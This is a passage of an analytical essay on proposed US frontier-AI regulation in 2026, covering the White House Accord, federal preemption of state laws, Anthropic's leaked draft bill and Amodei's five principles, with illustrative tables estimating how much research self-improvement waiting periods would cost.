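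Several of the companies that signed the White House Accord had spent September asking for binding federal oversight. AI Central argues that the Accord asks for less than any signatory had publicly demanded. The administration presented the Accord as an alternative to regulation. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that, at the signing, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. The economic theory of self-regulation would predict this pattern if a voluntary code were replacing a law.

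But the timing makes it hard to attribute the lack of a law to the Accord. The administration had repeatedly rejected sweeping legislation, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that the president had already opted in June for voluntary government review of models before release. Congress was out of session until after the November elections, so it could hardly have passed a major bill in the weeks after the signing.

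The Accord could also help prepare a law. It acknowledges that its measures "may make sense to codify into laws and regulations" over time. A legislator who wants mandatory audits could point out that six large companies have already accepted the idea, but an opponent could use the same fact to argue that a mandate is unnecessary.

Events in 2027 will be better evidence of whether the Accord delays or helps regulation. The Accord set no deadlines, but on 3 December officials gave the companies until the end of the year to hire outside auditors. The Accord will have delayed regulation if members of Congress reject a bill because the auditors are already at work, and helped it if they copy the Accord's audits into a bill and add penalties. The government's new Super Intelligence Force is due to report around the beginning of February. Among other things, it is considering how existing liability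 law could apply to AI companies, so the administration may prefer lawsuits after an accident to new rules beforehand.

### The fight over state laws

Congress has passed no AI law, and part of the debate in Washington is whether a future one should preempt, or override, state laws. A weak federal law that overrode California's and New York's could leave developers with fewer duties than they have now.

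In 2025, some politicians tried to block state regulation of AI without replacing it with federal rules, and Amodei publicly opposed the attempt. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes a later bipartisan draft that would make large developers address and disclose catastrophic risks. In exchange, states couldn't make or enforce laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years.

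Anthropic's own draft bill, which leaked in October 2026, also included preemption. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* sets out the bill's terms. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and developers could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have 72 hours after finishing its assessment to tell the department, which could then ask a federal judge to halt the model. No other part of the government could suspend the model. The risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and involve more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured.

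The word "imminent" would make the power to block very narrow. In the earlier example of 100 attempted attacks a year, an unguarded model raised the chance of success from 1% to 3%, which meant an average of two more successful attacks a year. That harm is foreseeable, but nobody could tell a judge when or where it would happen. A developer could argue that it wasn't imminent and keep selling the model until the evidence of harm was much stronger.

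Critics compared Anthropic's draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill from the summer. Charlie Bullock of the think tank LawAI, quoted by thezvi in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, found Anthropic's bill "pretty reasonable" but weaker because it gave officials almost no power to write detailed rules and less power to shut a model down in an emergency. He preferred its terms on auditors, who would work continuously and have better access to information. Hashim (2026) went further in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, warning that the bill could forestall stronger regulation. The bill would arguably also make it harder to prevent a dangerous release than it is under existing law.

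Anthropic had some reason to fear how officials might use a broad power. The administration banned the company from the Pentagon in February and made it suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June, according to CNA. Bullock accepted that a president could use emergency powers against a company he disliked. Requiring a judge's approval addresses that fear, but the fear is not a reason to make the judge wait until the danger is imminent.

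Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended the draft as a translation of proposals the company had made for months. Thezvi, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes him as saying that preemption should be narrow, "even scalpel-like", and that some members of Congress wouldn't support a bill without preemption. Cimino promised to make it clearer that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, confirmed the company would revise the text.

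By the end of November, Amodei had taken a stronger position. In a passage that Lotz quotes, he wrote that a federal bill should "primarily be a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas. He also wanted companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they had obeyed every new rule.

### Amodei's five principles

Amodei published an outline on 30 November 2026 for a law that would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. The table pairs each of his five principles, as summarized in Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* and by Parekh (2026) in *AI*, with the closest thing Anthropic was already doing.

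| Principle | What the law would require | What Anthropic does without a law |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Assess alignment, monitoring and security whenever the company starts to train a frontier model or use it internally; report serious incidents | It has begun assessing these internal risks |
| Testing and auditing | Let the government or licensed outsiders test for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security; regulators could block releases, training or internal use | It has paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improve, but no outsider can order a pause |
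| Embedded evaluators | Give outsiders access close to an employee's, on the model of bank supervision | METR has had such access since October |
| Speed limit on self-improvement | Wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successors | It plans to wait 14 days |
| Pacing the frontier | Regulators could block models that pass capability thresholds without matching gains in safety and security | It has delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks |

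In June he had proposed that the government be able to block a model's deployment. He now wanted it to be able to stop training and internal use as well, which matters if the main danger is that an unreleased model will help build a more capable one.

Anthropic's own steps are experiments, not permanent commitments, but they have already had some practical results. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* and Parekh, the company moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and related work, was moving more than 100 others, and found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its systems. The number of issues doesn't measure how serious they were.

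The fifth principle is the least complete. Amodei prefers capability thresholds to a cap on computing power, but he gives no values and would leave them to a qualified agency. In Business Standard's *Cyber experts question Anthropic CEO Amodei's proposals for AI regulation*, Pankit Desai, who runs a cybersecurity company, says the blocking power can't work until someone develops the measures. Desai is right about this principle, but a waiting period needs much less measurement. An evaluator would mainly have to know when training finished and what researchers then did with the model.

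### Fourteen days or ninety

The gap between Anthropic's 14 days and Amodei's proposed 60 to 90 shows that a company will accept a shorter wait on its own than it wants required of everyone. Suppose a developer finishes a new model every six weeks, and each model makes research 10% faster than the last. If the developer waits before using each new model while its rival uses every new model at once, the developer's researchers have to use older models in the meantime.

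| Length of wait | Which model researchers can use | Research lost compared with the rival |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | The newest for 28 days of every 42, otherwise the one before it | 3%, or 11 days a year |
| 60 days | One model behind for 24 days of every 42, otherwise two | 13%, or 46 days a year |
| 90 days | Two models behind for 36 days of every 42, otherwise three | 18%, or 67 days a year |

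A developer that adopted the 60-day wait alone would lose about as much each year as Anthropic did from the six-week delay that Amodei called very substantial. The 14-day wait causes about a quarter of that loss. If a law made every American developer wait 60 days, all would do less research, but none would fall behind another. A company therefore has a good reason to ask for a rule much stricter than the one it follows.

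This position is also convenient for Anthropic, which gets credit for proposing a 60-day wait while waiting only 14 days itself. Amodei says the company may lengthen its wait. Anthropic could make that statement more credible by promising to wait 30 days once a named rival agreed to do the same and let an evaluator check that it did, although antitrust law would make such an offer risky.

Andrew Yoon, head of research at the safety non-profit CivAI, considers even the proposed legal waits too short. He argued that nothing in Amodei's plan would stop AI progress from accelerating dramatically (Common Dreams, 2026). The invented numbers partly support his argument. METR put Anthropic's progress at about 1.9 times its earlier rate, and an 18% reduction would still leave it at about 1.6 times.

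The wait would slow research more if self-improvement became more powerful. If each model made research 30% faster instead of 10%, a 90-day wait would reduce a year's research by 43% instead of 18%. The rule would therefore slow research most in the situation that most worries its supporters. Amodei would also let an agency extend the wait.

A developer might try to avoid the rule by releasing improvements in small steps. The wait applies only to a significantly more capable model, so someone has to decide whether four models that are each 5% better should trigger it. Safety work is also exempt, but a tool that helps researchers find faults in a model may also help them make it more capable. Anthropic's trial could reveal problems like these before Congress passes a law that contains them.

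### OpenAI, a ban and the opponents of new rules

OpenAI also wants rules for everyone. According to AI Central, the company reversed its opposition to California's safety bills in September. In November, its leaders proposed a series of capability thresholds that resembles Amodei's fifth principle. Neither company has specified where the first threshold should be. Amodei's plan is more specific about time, since it includes a 60-day wait that a regulator could enforce even without agreement on how to measure intelligence.

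Bullock is sceptical that Anthropic's lobbying will match the essay by its chief executive, Amodei. He told readers to judge the company by its actions, and noted that the only federal bill it had supported was the October draft, which did little of what the essay describes. Amodei promised to make the legislation described in the essay one of his top priorities. Bullock proposed testing that promise by writing the strong bill the essay outlines and seeing whether Anthropic publicly supports it.

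Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go much further. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September, would permanently outlaw AI that surpasses human intellectual capabilities and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal regulations were in place. The pause would avoid the long argument over which models are dangerous, because it would apply to all advanced development at once. The permanent ban would still need a test for superintelligence, which developers would have to apply before they finished training such a system.

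Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project give a reason to prefer a broad rule. According to Common Dreams, they argue that scientists can't reliably determine what dangers a model will pose, so regulators who judge models one at a time may give a "stamp of approval" to risky work. The ambiguous biology tests make this a serious objection. It is a weaker objection to the embedded evaluators and the waiting period, which don't depend on a verdict that a particular model is safe.

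Amodei opposes a full pause because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, and because he expects great benefits from AI and thinks developers can build it safely. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that President Trump also cites competition with China, but to argue for lighter rules. Trump has dismissed warnings about AI as a hoax. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson worries more that developers want rules as a "moat" against competitors.

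An American waiting period would reduce the US lead over China. In the example, a 90-day rule could reduce it by up to 67 days a year, though probably by less, because Chinese developers learn partly from American ones. Amodei says the lead is rarely more than six to twelve months, so he wants the rules to come with tighter controls on chips, remote access to data centres and theft of model secrets. The AI Futures Project's long-term plan begins with an international agreement, but its later *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that starting with domestic regulation may be good.

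### What companies can do first and what needs a law

Companies can act much faster than legislatures. Anthropic switched on its bioweapon classifiers in May 2025, more than seven months before California's law took effect, and that law still doesn't require classifiers. Anthropic also had METR's staff working inside the company five weeks after promising to do so. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, but the law doesn't take effect until January 2027. By then, the developers it covers will probably have replaced their best models several times.

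Companies can also correct mistakes quickly. Anthropic rewrote its threshold for new biological weapons about three months after publishing it, because many existing models met the original wording. If Congress had put that wording in a statute, developers might have spent years under a rule that nobody thought made sense. Anthropic and OpenAI also gave their evaluators different terms, which shows legislators that a law has to specify who decides what an evaluator may investigate and publish.

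But a voluntary experiment doesn't bind the companies that decline to take part. Even among the twenty companies that signed the Seoul commitments, six had published no framework ten months after the deadline. Amodei concedes that one company backing out of its voluntary commitments is enough to endanger the public. His company would benefit from a rule that raised its rivals' costs, but the signatories' failure to publish is documented.

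Outsiders also need legal powers to check what companies do. King and Lenox needed the emissions reports that the government required from plants to show that the chemical industry's code wasn't working. METR had unusual access at Anthropic, yet the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. A law could require developers to show such evidence to officials in confidence. It would also have to address who pays evaluators. Even if an evaluator's fee doesn't depend on its verdict, as in Anthropic's draft bill, a developer that dislikes the verdict can hire someone else next time. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that badly designed outside assessment could protect AI companies more than people. A regulator could reduce that risk by assigning evaluators itself and paying them from a fee charged to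 all developers.

Only a government can force an unwilling company to stop. OpenAI and Anthropic have both held back their own models, but they can't make a rival do the same. The US government's suspension of Anthropic's models in June shows that officials already have some power of this kind. A statute could set out the grounds for using it and give the developer a right to appeal, so that officials couldn't use a safety power to settle a political quarrel.

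The timing of that power matters most for open-weight models, because a court order can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. For those models, a regulator would have to test and decide before the developer published the weights.
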